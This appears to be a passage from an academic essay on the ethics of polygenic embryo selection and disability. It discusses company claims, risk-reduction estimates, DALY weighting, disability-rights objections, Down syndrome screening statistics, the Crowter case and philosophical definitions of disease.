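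Procreative beneficence therefore has to rest on an impersonal claim rather than on a benefit to the child. The claim is that when the same number of people will exist either way, it is better if the people who do exist have better lives, even if nobody gains. Many people accept this in other cases. If a woman has a temporary illness that would give a child conceived now a painful condition, most people think she has a reason to wait a few months, although she would then have a different child. But on a person-affecting view, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for somebody. Someone with that view would see a strong reason to cure Ben but no reason, for the child's sake, to have Anna instead of him. The parents might still have reasons of their own, such as wanting to avoid watching a child die if one of the embryos carried the fatal infant disease.

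This changes what "preventing disease" can mean. Selection prevents cases of heart disease in the sense that fewer people in the next generation will have it if many couples transfer low-risk embryos. But it doesn't prevent the disease in any individual, because testing doesn't change an embryo's risk. ASRM wants patients to understand that testing "does not prevent disease development". In The Network State Podcast's *From Biological Chance to Biological Choice*, Noor Siddiqui, who founded the testing company Orchid, presents selection as a way for parents to protect their children. But the child who is born never faced the risks of the embryos that stayed in the freezer. And if the parents transfer those embryos later, selection will only have changed the order in which their children were born.

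DALYs do not capture the difference between selection and cure. With the invented disability weight of 0.2 for deafness, a gene therapy that gave a deaf baby full hearing would avert 16 DALYs, and so would transferring a hearing embryo instead of a deaf one. A system that ranked research by DALYs averted would therefore rate projects on better embryo tests and gene therapy as equally valuable, although only the therapy helps a particular child (and some deaf people would deny that it does). To give cures any priority, the system would have to record how each project would reduce the burden.

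### What companies sell

Martschenko and Trejo (2026), in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, name four companies that offer polygenic embryo selection. They say the leading ones are in the United States because the country has no rules for it. The UK, Germany and France have banned it, though loopholes exist. At least two of the four companies, Nucleus and Herasight, predict intelligence.

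Most of the details below come from Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a summer 2025 blog post defending the technology. Its author declares a conflict of interest in a footnote on Herasight's name.

| Company | What parents get | One of the company's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Genomic Prediction | Disease risks and an "embryo health score" | Choosing among five embryos lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes by 12 percentage points |
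| Orchid | Whole-genome sequencing, which can also find new mutations that neither parent carries | Screens for more than 1,000 genetic diseases |
| Nucleus | Disease risks and traits such as height, eye colour and IQ | Screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases |
| Herasight | Disease risks, a "polygenic longevity index", height and IQ | Choosing among five embryos adds about six IQ points |

Nobody has been able to check the predictions about adult diseases directly, because the children are still too young. Researchers have to test the scores on adults instead, and the best test compares siblings. A score can look accurate in the general population partly because it picks out people from better-off families, which doesn't help a couple choose between their embryos. BioEdge's *Predicting an embryo's future with 'polygenic risk scores' is 'unproven' and 'unethical'* (2025) quotes Francesca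 Forzano of the European Society of Human Genetics, who says there is no evidence that the scores can help with that choice, since people in one family vary so little.

The companies have responded with tests within families. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* claims that such tests show the company's predictors are ready for use on embryos and are the best on the market. *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* (Cordogan, Starr and colleagues, 2025) also compares relatives, and its co-authors include Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus. Tests within families are the right kind of evidence, but much of that evidence comes from people who sell embryo screening.

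### How much selection lowers the risk

Klausner, Revital and colleagues (2026), in *PEStimate*, offer a free calculator that does not come from a company. They assume that everyone has an underlying liability to a disease and develops it if that liability passes a threshold:

liability = polygenic score + other genetic factors + non-genetic factors

Scores have only half as much variance among embryos from the same parents as among unrelated people, because the embryos share part of their score. Genomic Prediction built its own calculator from data on unrelated people, and Klausner and colleagues say that it therefore overestimates the benefit of choosing among embryos.

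Klausner and colleagues also found that every earlier estimate wrongly assumed the chosen embryo would be born. Even embryos with normal chromosomes often fail to implant or end in miscarriage. Suppose a couple screens five embryos for a disease that affects 1% of people, using a score that explains 10% of the variance in liability. If all five could become babies, choosing the one with the lowest score would cut the risk from 1% to a little over 0.4%. But suppose each transfer has a 40% chance of a live birth, the rate they use in their main comparison. Then in 28% of the cycles that lead to a baby, only one of the five embryos could have become one, so ranking them makes no difference. Averaged over all cycles that lead to a baby, the risk is about 0.7%, so the reduction is about half as large.

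Even a correct figure can mislead parents if a company gives it as a relative risk. ASRM cites an estimate that selection lowers the risk of type 1 diabetes by 35%. Since only 0.34% of Americans have the disease, the absolute reduction is 0.12 percentage points, and more than 800 couples would have to use the test for one fewer child to develop it.

The differences also look small in real embryos. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* compared choosing embryos by a breast cancer score with choosing by the standard grading of embryo quality. The chosen embryos typically differed by 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and the study does not support using the scores on their own in everyday care. The evidence for autism is weaker still. The review *Prenatal genomics and autism* found no validated threshold at which a polygenic score would justify a clinical decision before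 birth.

ASRM concludes that clinics should not offer polygenic embryo testing as a service and that anyone who performs it should do so under a research ethics board. It worries that parents will go through extra rounds of IVF in search of a better score. BioEdge reports that a client of a Washington state clinic had genetically normal embryos but asked for a second cycle because she was unhappy with their scores.

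The scores may still be useful to a couple who are already going through IVF and have several embryos, since even a small reduction in risk might be worth the price. Astral Codex Ten points out that if Genomic Prediction is right that it can cut the risk of type 2 diabetes by 12 percentage points, its fee of $3,250 for five embryos works out at about $27,000 for each case avoided, before counting any other disease. But that figure depends on the company's own claim, and Klausner and colleagues criticise its calculator.

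### How many risks become one score

A couple may find that one embryo has the lowest risk of cancer and another the lowest risk of schizophrenia. To help them choose, companies combine the risks into a single score. According to Metacelsus (2026), in *Embryo selection and economic discounting*, a LessWrong post by a prospective father who plans to use embryo selection, they can do this by adding up the DALYs that each embryo's predicted diseases would cost:

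expected burden = (risk of disease 1 × DALYs lost to disease 1) + (risk of disease 2 × DALYs lost to disease 2) + …

The embryo with the lowest disease burden gets the best health score. Metacelsus shows DALY scores for five of the couple's embryos. The risks are often correlated, so selecting against one disease can help with another. For example, the embryos with a high risk of schizophrenia also tended to have a high risk of bipolar disorder. ASRM, however, warns that selecting on one trait may affect others in unintended ways.

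Somebody chose the diseases and the weights in this sum, as Every Cure did for its index. ASRM notes that a company's panel covers only some diseases, which creates a hierarchy among diseases. A parent who sees only the final score may not know which judgements about quality of life went into it.

### What faster medicine does to the score

These scores weight heart disease heavily because it kills so many people today, which Metacelsus argues is a mistake. A boy born in 2027 with a high risk of heart disease probably won't have problems until middle age, and by 2072 doctors will probably treat the disease very differently. Statins already lower cholesterol, and the GLP-1 drugs have made type 2 diabetes a smaller problem. Some of these drugs are expensive now, but they will be generic long before the boy needs them. So diseases that doctors will probably be able to treat by the time a child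 is grown should count for less.

An invented example shows how this can change the choice. Suppose heart disease causes 10 DALYs and schizophrenia, which usually starts in early adulthood, causes 20. Suppose also that, by the time the child could develop either disease, better treatment will remove 80% of the harm of heart disease but only 20% of the harm of schizophrenia.

| | Embryo A | Embryo B |
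|---|---|---|
| Risk of heart disease | 40% | 30% |
| Risk of schizophrenia | 0.5% | 3% |
| Expected DALYs lost with today's medicine | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Expected DALYs lost with future medicine | 0.88 | 1.08 |

The parents should choose B under today's weights but A under the discounted weights. The discounted weights also shrink the difference between the embryos from 0.5 to 0.2 DALYs, so there is less to gain from testing.

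People who disagree about embryo testing can agree that selecting against a disease does less good if the disease can be treated, now or in the future. ASRM wants counsellors to discuss whether the diseases in question may become treatable. In The Hastings Center's *Polygenic Embryo Screening*, Sheetal Soni and Savulescu say that selecting against heart disease is arguably an extreme intervention because people can already prevent and treat it, though they also see a case that parents are obliged to select for health. It is much harder to agree on how much treatment reduces the benefit of selection. Metacelsus notes that heart disease has been the leading cause of death in the United States since at least 1950, so decades of better treatment have not changed its rank.

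The discount would be enormous if Amodei is right about AI. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports his September 2026 prediction that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. A child born in 2027 would be no older than about nine when the cures arrived, so most diseases of adulthood would hardly matter to the choice of embryo. Amodei's earlier hope that embryo screening will prevent most genetic disease is hard to reconcile with this prediction, because the sooner cures arrive, the less screening is needed.

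Faster medical progress would reduce some weights more than others. Diseases that kill in infancy would keep most of their weight until a cure existed, and so would conditions that shape a person's development from the start, such as intellectual disability and, for those who count it as a disease, autism. A cure for heart disease would not make intelligence less useful. As doctors learned to treat the diseases that almost everyone wants to avoid, the remaining reasons to select would increasingly concern the traits that people disagree about most. Deafness from OTOF variants is a partial exception, since doctors can already offer children gene therapy for it.

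A research-ranking system would influence this process. If it put heart disease first and researchers found a cure, parents would have less reason to select against heart disease. A condition that ranked low would keep its weight in embryo scores, and more parents would select against it. ASRM warns that such selection could limit research funding and clinical experience for the conditions concerned. With fewer patients, the condition would then rank even lower in any system that multiplies burden by the number of people affected. (Every Cure's index would be less prone to this, because the number of patients barely changes its totals.)

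### From diseases to preferred traits

Martschenko and Trejo accept that it is hard to object when a parent with schizophrenia or Crohn's disease wants to spare a child the same illness. They worry that screening for such conditions could lead to selection for intelligence, athleticism or even skin tone. ASRM distinguishes disease from other traits and declares trait selection outside the scope of reproductive medicine. Parents may not make the same distinction. Dolan (2026) found in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* that Americans who had to pick between two embryos avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

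Savulescu accepts the conclusion. If disease matters only because of its effect on wellbeing, parents who select for intelligence are acting on the same reason as parents who select against asthma. Savulescu and Kahane redefine disability so that it also depends on wellbeing. In 2001 Savulescu defended selection for non-disease genes even if it maintains or increases social inequality. In their essay, Savulescu and Soni take inequality more seriously. They argue that people have a right to basic reproductive selection, as they do to basic health care, and that access should not depend on the ability to pay.

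The principle rules out some preferences. Parents who want blue eyes for their looks have no reason that Savulescu would recognise, unless eye colour affects how well the child's life goes. Skin tone is a harder case, because a child with lighter skin may well have an easier life in a racist society, so the principle seems to give parents a reason to select for it. Savulescu and Kahane can reply that other reasons outweigh this one, such as the harm to other people with darker skin, and that the right response is to fight racism. But disabled people who accept the social model can make the same argument about much of the disadvantage that comes with their conditions.

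## The case against selecting out disability

Society doesn't cause all the difficulties of a disability, so the social model can't be the whole case against selection. Critics have other arguments, which support different conclusions. Some are objections to a public screening programme but not to a couple's private choice. The claim that an embryo is already a living human being would be an objection even to testing embryos for the fatal infant disease.

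### The message that selection sends

Adrienne Asch, a bioethicist who was blind, and her colleague Erik Parens made the expressivist objection prominent in a 1999 report for the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. *Is selecting better than modifying* quotes their comparison of selection with ordinary discrimination, where "a single trait stands in for the whole". A couple who wanted a baby learn one fact about the fetus and, knowing nothing else about the child, no longer want this one. The philosopher Susan Wendell, quoted in *Hostile environments*, thinks widespread selective abortion sends disabled people the message that "we do not want any more like you".

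*Disability, Relational Equality, and the Expressivist Objection* (Magnusson, 2025) divides the objection into two claims: that selection expresses a negative judgement about disabled people, and that expressing this judgement wrongs them.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan replies that a decision expresses a judgement only if nobody could be moved to make the decision, or could rationally make it, without accepting the judgement. Parents may end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome because they fear their marriage would not survive the strain, without thinking that people with Down syndrome are worth less than others.

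Magnusson finds Buchanan's reply incomplete. Parents could have harmless reasons, but that doesn't show that they do, and the fear of strain may itself rest on a caricature of life with a disabled child. People can also express things they don't intend. Someone who burns a flag as art, for example, can hardly complain when onlookers take it as an insult. But flag-burning is a public act with a familiar meaning, whereas hardly anyone outside the clinic knows which embryo a couple transferred, let alone why. Buchanan's reply therefore seems good enough for private choices.

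It works less well for governments. A health service that offers every pregnant woman a test for Down syndrome has chosen that condition from many others, and it has to justify the cost in public. Magnusson cites Parens and Asch, who observe that cost-cutting health systems, especially in the United States, often encourage testing because it will mean fewer children with expensive medical needs.

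Buchanan also argues that people can want fewer disabilities without thinking less of disabled people, just as oncologists don't insult their patients by trying to get rid of cancer. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* makes the same point about folic acid, which pregnant women take to prevent defects of the brain and spine. But folic acid protects a child who will exist anyway, whereas selection replaces one possible child with another. The analogy also fails for Deaf people who regard deafness as part of who they are. Buchanan and his co-authors answer that few conditions are like deafness in this respect. Tay-Sachs disease, for example, has no culture associated with it, and it destroys a child's nervous system and usually kills within a few years.

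The bioethicist Timothy Murphy argues that even if screening sends a demeaning message, it does disabled people no harm that would justify restricting parents, since disabled people can study, travel and form relationships as before. Magnusson replies that laws segregating washrooms by race would have wronged the people they marked as inferior even if the washrooms had been equally good, because a state owes all its citizens equal respect.

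Magnusson applies this objection to a government that funds tests for achondroplasia in embryos and early pregnancies. Many of the disadvantages of dwarfism come from stigma and poor accommodation, so the government could not plausibly claim to be protecting anyone's welfare, and people with dwarfism would have a legitimate complaint. With Tay-Sachs disease, the parents' interest in avoiding a short life of great suffering may outweigh a similar complaint. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how bad a condition would be in a fair society. The objection can't settle the dispute about disability weights, because people need to settle that dispute before they can apply the objection.

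Asch wanted doctors to change how they talk about disability and to give prospective parents fuller information about it, but she did not want to ban any tests. A partial ban could even send a worse message about disability. *An autonomy-based approach to assisted suicide* describes the argument that a rule allowing tests only for "severe" conditions insults the people who have them, because it makes official which conditions justify ending a pregnancy. A disease list for research carries less of this risk if it is long. Every Cure's index covers 22,701 diseases, so being on it singles nobody out, and any insult would have to come from the scores.

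### Whether disability makes a life worse

Parents would have much less reason to select against disability if it didn't make lives worse. In *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes argues that disability is a mere difference, comparable to being gay. Gay people may have harder lives in a hostile society, but being gay doesn't by itself make anyone worse off. Barnes restricts the argument to physical disabilities, so it doesn't directly cover Down syndrome or autism.

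The mere-difference view is compatible with disabled people missing out on some things. According to Magnusson, Barnes distinguishes being worse off in one respect from being worse off overall. A deaf person can't enjoy the sound of music, but may gain a rich language and a close community, and the overall effect can be neutral or even good. Much depends on what the person wants from life and on the people around them. On the island of Martha's Vineyard in the late nineteenth century, 1 in 155 babies was born deaf. Many hearing islanders used sign language, and they saw deafness as a harmless difference.

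If Barnes is right about deafness, procreative beneficence gives parents no reason to prefer a hearing embryo, except where society treats deaf people badly. Critics such as the philosopher Jeff McMahan reply that a view like this would seem to permit causing disability. On such a view, a doctor who deafened a hearing baby would only be exchanging one neutral trait for another, but almost everyone thinks deafening the baby would be terrible.

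Barnes answers that an act can be wrong even if it leaves the victim no worse off overall. Changing an adult's sexual orientation without consent would be wrong even though no orientation is worse than another, and disabling an adult is wrong for the same reason. Someone who becomes disabled also has to give up plans and learn new ways of doing things, which is hard even if life afterwards is just as good.

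This is convincing for adults but less so for babies, who have no plans that they would have to abandon. Barnes can still say that nobody should interfere with a baby's body without a good reason, but that rule also seems to count against gene therapy that gives a deaf baby hearing. A defender of the mere-difference view could reply that hearing protects the child from a society that treats deaf people badly, but this makes the therapy comparable to lightening a child's skin, which few hearing parents would accept.

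The reply about causing disability is a weak objection to choosing a deaf embryo, because the choice doesn't make any hearing child deaf. Popham recounts in *Embryos Are Not People, but Disability Is Difference* how a deaf couple in Maryland used sperm from a deaf friend because they wanted a deaf baby. Commentators accused them of creating "victims from birth", but the child could not have been born to them any other way.

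UK law forbids clinics from selecting an embryo they know has an abnormality leading to serious disability. The United States has no such law, but clinics may refuse to transfer an embryo, and Popham reports that doctors have generally turned down requests for a disabled child. One doctor in Maryland explained that "dwarfism and deafness are not the norm". Red hair is not the norm either, so to justify refusing, the doctor must also claim that deafness is bad for the child, which Barnes denies.

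### What disability contributes

Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, a scholar of disability and culture, thinks a world with fewer deaf people would be worse than the present one, whereas on the mere-difference view it might be no worse. In *The Case for Conserving Disability* (2012), she argues that disability belongs to the human condition and gives everyone something of value. Disabled people have stories that others would not think to tell, and they know things about bodies, buildings and depending on others that non-disabled people usually find out late in life. They also teach those around them to accept what nobody planned. In *The Disability Rights Critique of Technologies that Eliminate Human Genetic Variation* (2023), she introduces a collection that draws its evidence from the lives of disabled people, their families and communities rather than from clinical data.

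The obvious reply is that a benefit to other people is a poor reason for a child to have a painful condition, and that no couple has a duty to the world to have a child with sickle cell anaemia. Accidents, illness and old age would also still cause a great deal of disability if there were no inherited conditions. Garland-Thomson can answer that she opposes a society-wide effort to eliminate disability and isn't telling any couple what to do. Her case seems strongest for deafness, because sign languages and Deaf communities need enough people to keep them going.

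Grue observes in *Good Lives* that technology companies have begun to welcome a hint of autism when it comes with unusual productivity, and that society has long accepted disabled people who can prove themselves useful, whom Grue calls the "able-disabled". This should worry anyone who argues that disability is worth conserving for what it contributes, because people with profound intellectual disabilities may then seem to have a weaker claim than a brilliant autistic engineer. Garland-Thomson isn't thinking of economic usefulness, but an argument from contribution invites people to ask how much each condition contributes.

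A research-ranking system that counted DALYs would ignore her argument altogether, because the end of a sign language would not register as a cost.

### Children as gifts

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher, objects to selection even when it harms nobody and sends no message. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), he argues that parents should receive children as gifts and stay open to what they did not choose. He thinks that trying to control what a child will be like damages this attitude, even if the child turns out well. He does not object to medicine that heals a sick child. Ástríður Stefánsdóttir, an Icelandic ethicist, makes a related point about prenatal screening in UNRIC's *Declining birth rates of children with Downs Syndrome in the Nordic countries* (2026): "We believe in choosing instead of accepting". She would still support parents' private choices, but she thinks that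 which tests a health service should offer is a political question, and that disabled people and their families should be central to answering it.

In *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Waters, Graham and colleagues (2025) argue that an embryo is a living human being who deserves respect from the start, so discarding it for its genes would be wrong "even if embryo screening were flawless". They also think selected children suffer. Their evidence is a *Wired* article in which a psychologist describes young people who feel like projects because their parents chose donors or screened embryos for particular traits. But these are anecdotes, often about very ambitious parents, who might have put the same pressure on a child conceived in the ordinary way.

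Parents who select an embryo can still love whatever child they have, and they will know very little about that child in advance. A couple with five embryos can't simply receive a child, though Sandel could tell them to leave the choice to chance. That seems reasonable when the embryos differ by a few IQ points, but much less so when two of the five carry the fatal infant disease. Heritage's argument about the embryo applies to that case too, but it depends on a premise that many people reject. It also counts against IVF without testing, which leaves embryos unused too.

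Waters and colleagues have a separate objection to AI. Companies now use machine learning to rank embryos from images and genetic data, and Heritage complains of "opaque, data-driven systems that make judgments once reserved for human conscience". An embryologist who picks the healthiest-looking embryo by eye isn't very transparent either. The report calls for developers to disclose a system's training data, its results in tests for bias and how humans oversee it. These rules would reduce the opacity, but they would not satisfy someone who thinks that no person or machine should rank embryos at all.

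The disclosure rules would also make sense for research-ranking systems such as Every Cure's, whatever one thinks about embryos.

### Down syndrome before and after screening

Many critics also make the empirical claim that selection harms people who already have the condition. Waters and colleagues predict that parents who decline testing will face contempt, that social support will shrink, and that "research dollars will dry up" as fewer affected children are born. Down syndrome is a good test of these predictions because several countries have screened for it for decades.

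Denmark began offering all pregnant women free screening for Down syndrome in 2004. In *National screening guidelines and developments in prenatal diagnoses and live births*, Lou, Petersen and colleagues (2018) used the national registry to follow births from 1973 to 2016. More than 90% of women accepted screening, and births of children with Down syndrome fell suddenly, then settled at between 23 and 35 a year. There were 31 in 2005 (Medical Xpress, 2008), half the earlier number according to The Copenhagen Post's *Record low numbers of children with Down Syndrome being born*. In 2019 there were 18. Lou and colleagues found that most of the children with Down syndrome born after the change were diagnosed after birth. Many of their parents therefore never made a choice about Down syndrome.

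In the United States the picture is different. de Graaf, Buckley and Skotko (2020), in *People living with Down syndrome in the USA*, estimate how many more babies would have been born without terminations:

reduction = births prevented ÷ (actual births + births prevented)

About 5,200 babies with Down syndrome were born in 2014, 33% fewer than the roughly 7,800 who would have been born without terminations. About 3,500 women ended a pregnancy because of Down syndrome, which is more than the 2,600 births prevented, presumably because some of the pregnancies would have ended in miscarriage. The often-quoted termination rate of 74% is much higher than the reduction in births because it covers only American parents who receive a prenatal diagnosis, and many parents never have the test.

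The share of American babies born with Down syndrome rose from 10.1 per 10,000 in the 1980s to 12.3 in the 2000s. Older women are more likely to have a child with the condition, and the rising age of mothers increased the share slightly more than terminations reduced it. In the Netherlands these two effects roughly cancelled out. *Older mothers and increased impact of prenatal screening* found no significant trend in the birth rate from 2000 to 2013, although the reduction in Down syndrome births from screening grew from 29% in 2000 to 45% in 2010.

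de Graaf, LaChance and colleagues (2025), in *People living with Down syndrome in Canada*, compare countries for the years 2011 to 2015.

| Place | Reduction in births from terminations |
|---|---|
| United States | 32% |
| Canada | 43% |
| New Zealand | 61% |
| Europe, without the former East bloc | 62% |
| Australia | 64% |

Even among western European countries where abortion was widely available, the reduction ranged from 40% in Sweden to 84% in Spain. *Down syndrome screening and diagnosis practices* (Wilmot, de Graaf and colleagues, 2023) lists many possible reasons for such differences, including religion, the cost of tests, support for families and how counsellors present the choice. In Denmark, doctors and families present screening in a positive light. In the Netherlands, the law gives patients a right not to know, and fewer women have the tests.

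The timing of the fall in Denmark makes the national offer by far the most likely cause. Elsewhere the cause is harder to identify. In Canada, the reduction rose from just above 40% to 53% after some provinces began to pay for a more accurate blood test, but de Graaf and colleagues say only that the two may be related.

The effects of changes in abortion law are no easier to trace. Santoro, Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Down syndrome birth rate post Dobbs decision*, expected births of children with Down syndrome to rise after the US Supreme Court let states restrict abortion in 2022, but found no increase, even in the restrictive states. They used birth certificates, which recorded 53 cases per 100,000 births. The Adult Down Syndrome Center's *People Living with Down Syndrome* (2024) puts the true rate in 2018 at 132. Since the certificates miss more than half of cases, they could also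 miss a modest change.

### What happened to the people already living with it

The number of Americans with Down syndrome grew from about 50,000 in 1950 to 214,000 in 2014, mostly because they live much longer. Median life expectancy was about four years for those born in 1950 and is now 58. According to Massachusetts General Hospital, past terminations have made the population with Down syndrome 21% smaller in the United States and 27% smaller in Europe than it would otherwise be.

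Medical care improved enormously while screening spread. Legal protection improved too, and Magnusson notes that critics of the expressivist objection often mention this. Massachusetts has one of the highest reductions in Down syndrome births of any US state, 54%. It also has what the geneticist Brian Skotko calls an outstanding network of parents who talk to expectant couples about raising a child with the condition. NIH started INCLUDE, a research programme dedicated to Down syndrome, in 2018, decades after American women began having prenatal tests.

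These facts count against the simple prediction that support collapses once screening is common. They don't show that screening does no harm, because support might have improved even more without it. The period also brought heart surgery for infants, the closure of many large institutions and the disability rights movement. Rich countries also tend to pay for both screening and good services. The number of Americans with Down syndrome hasn't fallen yet, so the American record can't show what happens to a group that shrinks. Iceland, where only two or three children with Down syndrome are born each year, would be more informative, but researchers would need a long time to study so few people.

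Having fewer people with a condition doesn't always mean less research into it. US law gives companies extra incentives to develop drugs for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. De Graaf and colleagues estimate that the number of Americans with Down syndrome was below that limit until 2008. Without terminations, it would have passed the limit earlier.

The evidence on stigma is more troubling, though it doesn't establish a cause. *More Danes choosing to keep Down's Syndrome babies* (The Copenhagen Post, 2018) describes a 2015 Danish survey in which 70% of respondents said they would abort a fetus with Down syndrome because they didn't think the child would have a worthy life. Screening may have led Danes to this view, or they may have accepted screening because they already held it. The national Down syndrome association says the view has been changing as people learn that those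 with the condition can live independently. Wilmot and colleagues cite research in which parents who continued a pregnancy reported pressure to end it. The way some doctors and relatives treat screening causes this harm directly, and better counselling could reduce the pressure without taking the test away.

### Heidi Crowter's case against the abortion law

Heidi Crowter, a British campaigner who has Down syndrome, asked the courts to find that the country's abortion law wrongs people like her. In Great Britain, most abortions must take place within 24 weeks. But the Abortion Act 1967, as Parliament amended it in 1990, sets no limit if two doctors believe there is a substantial risk that the child would be "seriously handicapped". Crowter said that learning about this rule "made me feel less valued than other people".

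Heidi Crowter brought the claim with Máire Lea-Wilson, whose son Aidan has Down syndrome. In *R (Crowter and Ors) v SSHSC* (Singh and Lieven, 2021), the High Court rejected arguments based on the rights of the fetus and on the rights of living disabled people. The claimants could appeal only on the rights of living disabled people, because the European Convention on Human Rights gives a fetus no rights.

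They relied mainly on Article 8, the right to respect for private life, which they said protects a disabled person's sense of identity and self-worth. They argued that the law interfered with that right by conveying that disabled lives are worth less, which made the case close to a legal test of the expressivist objection. Robinson (2023) writes in *The disability ground in abortion law and the negative message* that the appeal raises important questions about whether people can challenge a law because of its message.

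In *Crowter and Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2022), the Court of Appeal unanimously dismissed the appeal. The judges accepted that the law upsets and offends many disabled people, who may take it to imply that their lives have less value. But they held that this perception is not enough by itself to interfere with anyone's Article 8 rights. Lady Justice Thirlwall added that the decision to have an abortion belongs to the woman. The court would have upheld the law even if it had found an interference, because the Convention gives legislatures wide discretion to balance the interests involved. It also rejected the discrimination claim under Article 14.

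Lord Justice Underhill, who gave the main judgment, also found that the rule does not play "any significant role" in causing discriminatory attitudes, as quoted by Right To Life UK, which campaigns against abortion. He stressed that the court was deciding only a question of law, and that Parliament has to decide whether such abortions should be legal. The ruling therefore does not refute Magnusson's ethical argument, because a state can treat citizens with too little respect without breaching the Convention.

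Crowter applied to the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, according to Laver's *Crowter Euro campaign* (2023). In November 2025 the court ruled against Poland in a case from the opposite side of the debate, involving a woman who had travelled abroad for an abortion after Poland's constitutional court struck down disability as a ground for abortion. ADF International's *European Court of Human Rights Undermines Right to Life* (2025) criticises the ruling.

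### From embryos to research agendas

When a research-ranking system puts a condition near the top, the projects that follow may differ widely. For achondroplasia, researchers could develop a drug that makes bones grow, a cheaper embryo test, or a better treatment for sleep apnoea, a common complication that interrupts breathing at night. The arguments against selection apply more strongly to some of these projects than to others.

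| | Growth drug | Embryo test | Sleep apnoea treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressivist objection | Some force, if it suggests that people with dwarfism need fixing | Most force, especially if the state pays | Almost none |
| Mere-difference view | Useful to those who want it, but no gain in wellbeing to assume | No reason to prefer an embryo without the condition | A clear benefit |
| Conservation argument | Counts against it if most families accept the drug | Counts against it | Counts in its favour, since people live longer |
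| Children as gifts | Little force if the drug counts as healing | Full force | None |

Helping people with achondroplasia breathe at night is compatible with respecting them. The decision about the growth drug is harder because it works only while bones are still growing, so parents have to decide for a child who may later identify with the condition. Magnusson reports that Little People of America, an organisation of people with dwarfism, holds that such treatments "are not necessary" for a healthy and productive life. But the drug at least affects a particular child, who can later say whether it helped or harmed them.

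For other conditions, a cure for living people raises few of these objections. Spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that weakens the muscles and in its worst form kills in infancy, can now be treated with effective drugs and a gene therapy, and embryos can be tested for it. *Drugs, genes and screens* discusses the disability critique of the tests, which concerns hurtful attitudes and intolerance of diversity. Hardly anyone thinks a doctor who treats a baby with the disease expresses such an attitude.

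The projects are not always separate in practice, because the same discovery can lead to both a treatment and a test. In 1959 Jérôme Lejeune and his colleagues in Paris reported that people with Down syndrome have an extra chromosome 21. Lejeune hoped for a treatment and became a prominent opponent of abortion, but doctors used the discovery to diagnose the condition before birth. Research into the causes of autism could also lead to tests. A team looking for a way to help autistic people would publish any new genetic variants it found, and the embryo-testing companies could add them to their scores.

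## Whether a scientific definition of disease can settle the matter

If biological facts determined which conditions are diseases, a research-ranking system could take its disease list from them, and nobody would have to decide whether deafness or autism belongs on it. Mondo, the catalogue that Every Cure uses, doesn't supply such a list, because its rule, taken literally, would count red hair as a disease. Philosophers of medicine have been trying to state a better rule for about fifty years.

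### Four definitions

The best-known biological definition is Christopher Boorse's. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, builds it in four steps:

1. Compare a person with others of the same species, sex and age group.
2. The normal function of a body part is whatever it typically contributes, in that group, to survival and reproduction. The heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping sound, because only the pumping helps anyone survive.
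3. A person is healthy if every part is ready to perform all its normal functions, when the occasion arises, with at least typical efficiency.
4. A disease is an internal state that lowers one or more of these abilities below typical efficiency.

"Typical" covers a range around the average, so for any one function the test for disease is

efficiency of the part < group average − margin

Red hair is not a disease, however rare, because it impairs no function. Deafness is a disease because a deaf person's ears do much less than ears typically do at that age. Boorse can say this without judging whether deafness is bad for people. He also counts limits on function caused by the environment, such as lung irritation from polluted air, as diseases, even if everybody has them.

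Boorse admits that how far below average an ability must be to count as diseased is a convention, not a biological fact. He thinks the exact cutoff seldom matters, because most diseases involve very unusual deficits. It matters more for mild conditions. If an ability follows a bell curve, about 2% of people fall more than two standard deviations below the average, but about 16% fall more than one below it.

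Biology may not settle which group a person should be compared with, either. A heavy drinker's damaged liver may work normally by the standards of heavy drinkers, and a deaf person's ears work normally by the standards of deaf people. Wiśniewski, in *On Elselijn Kingma's What Is It to Be Healthy?*, calls the choice of group the crucial point of Boorse's account. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues that Boorse cannot defend his claim that health depends only on empirical facts. Boorse compares people of the same age and sex because, he argues, the body's design varies with both. An infant's skeleton grows, for example, and an adult's doesn't. That is a good reason to compare infants with infants, but it doesn't obviously rule out every other way of grouping people.

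Jerome Wakefield (2014) agrees with Boorse that a disorder requires a dysfunction, the failure of some part of the body or mind to perform its biological function, and that scientists can identify dysfunctions without making value judgements. But he adds a second condition:

disorder = dysfunction + harm to the person

Whether something harms a person is partly a question of values, so Wakefield's account is a hybrid. He also differs from Boorse in how he understands a part's function: he looks at the effects for which natural selection favoured the part in the past, while Boorse looks at what it contributes now (Boorse 2024, *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*).

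Normativists think that calling something a disease involves a value judgement. Engelhardt, in *The concepts of health and disease*, argues that the word both describes and evaluates a condition. In the broadest version, a disease is anything that a society considers bad and medicine can address. Cooper (2002), in *Disease*, gives a more exact version, in which a disease is bad to have, we consider the person who has it unlucky, and it is potentially medically treatable. The first condition separates diseases from mere differences, the second excludes unpleasant but normal experiences such as teething, and the third excludes misfortunes such as debts and lawsuits.

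Someone has to judge whether a condition is bad, and "bad" can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* distinguishes judging that a condition is bad for the person who has it from judging that it is bad for everyone else. Some theorists suspect that the second judgement is often mistaken for the first. This is a serious worry for a disease list, because a government that wanted to spend less on care could easily present its own interest as concern for patients.

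The welfarist account drops biological normality altogether. In the version that Savulescu and Kahane (2011), in *Disability*, defend, a disability is any stable physical or psychological trait that significantly reduces a person's wellbeing in given circumstances, leaving out whatever part of the reduction comes from other people's prejudice:

harm of a trait = wellbeing without it − wellbeing with it − loss due to prejudice

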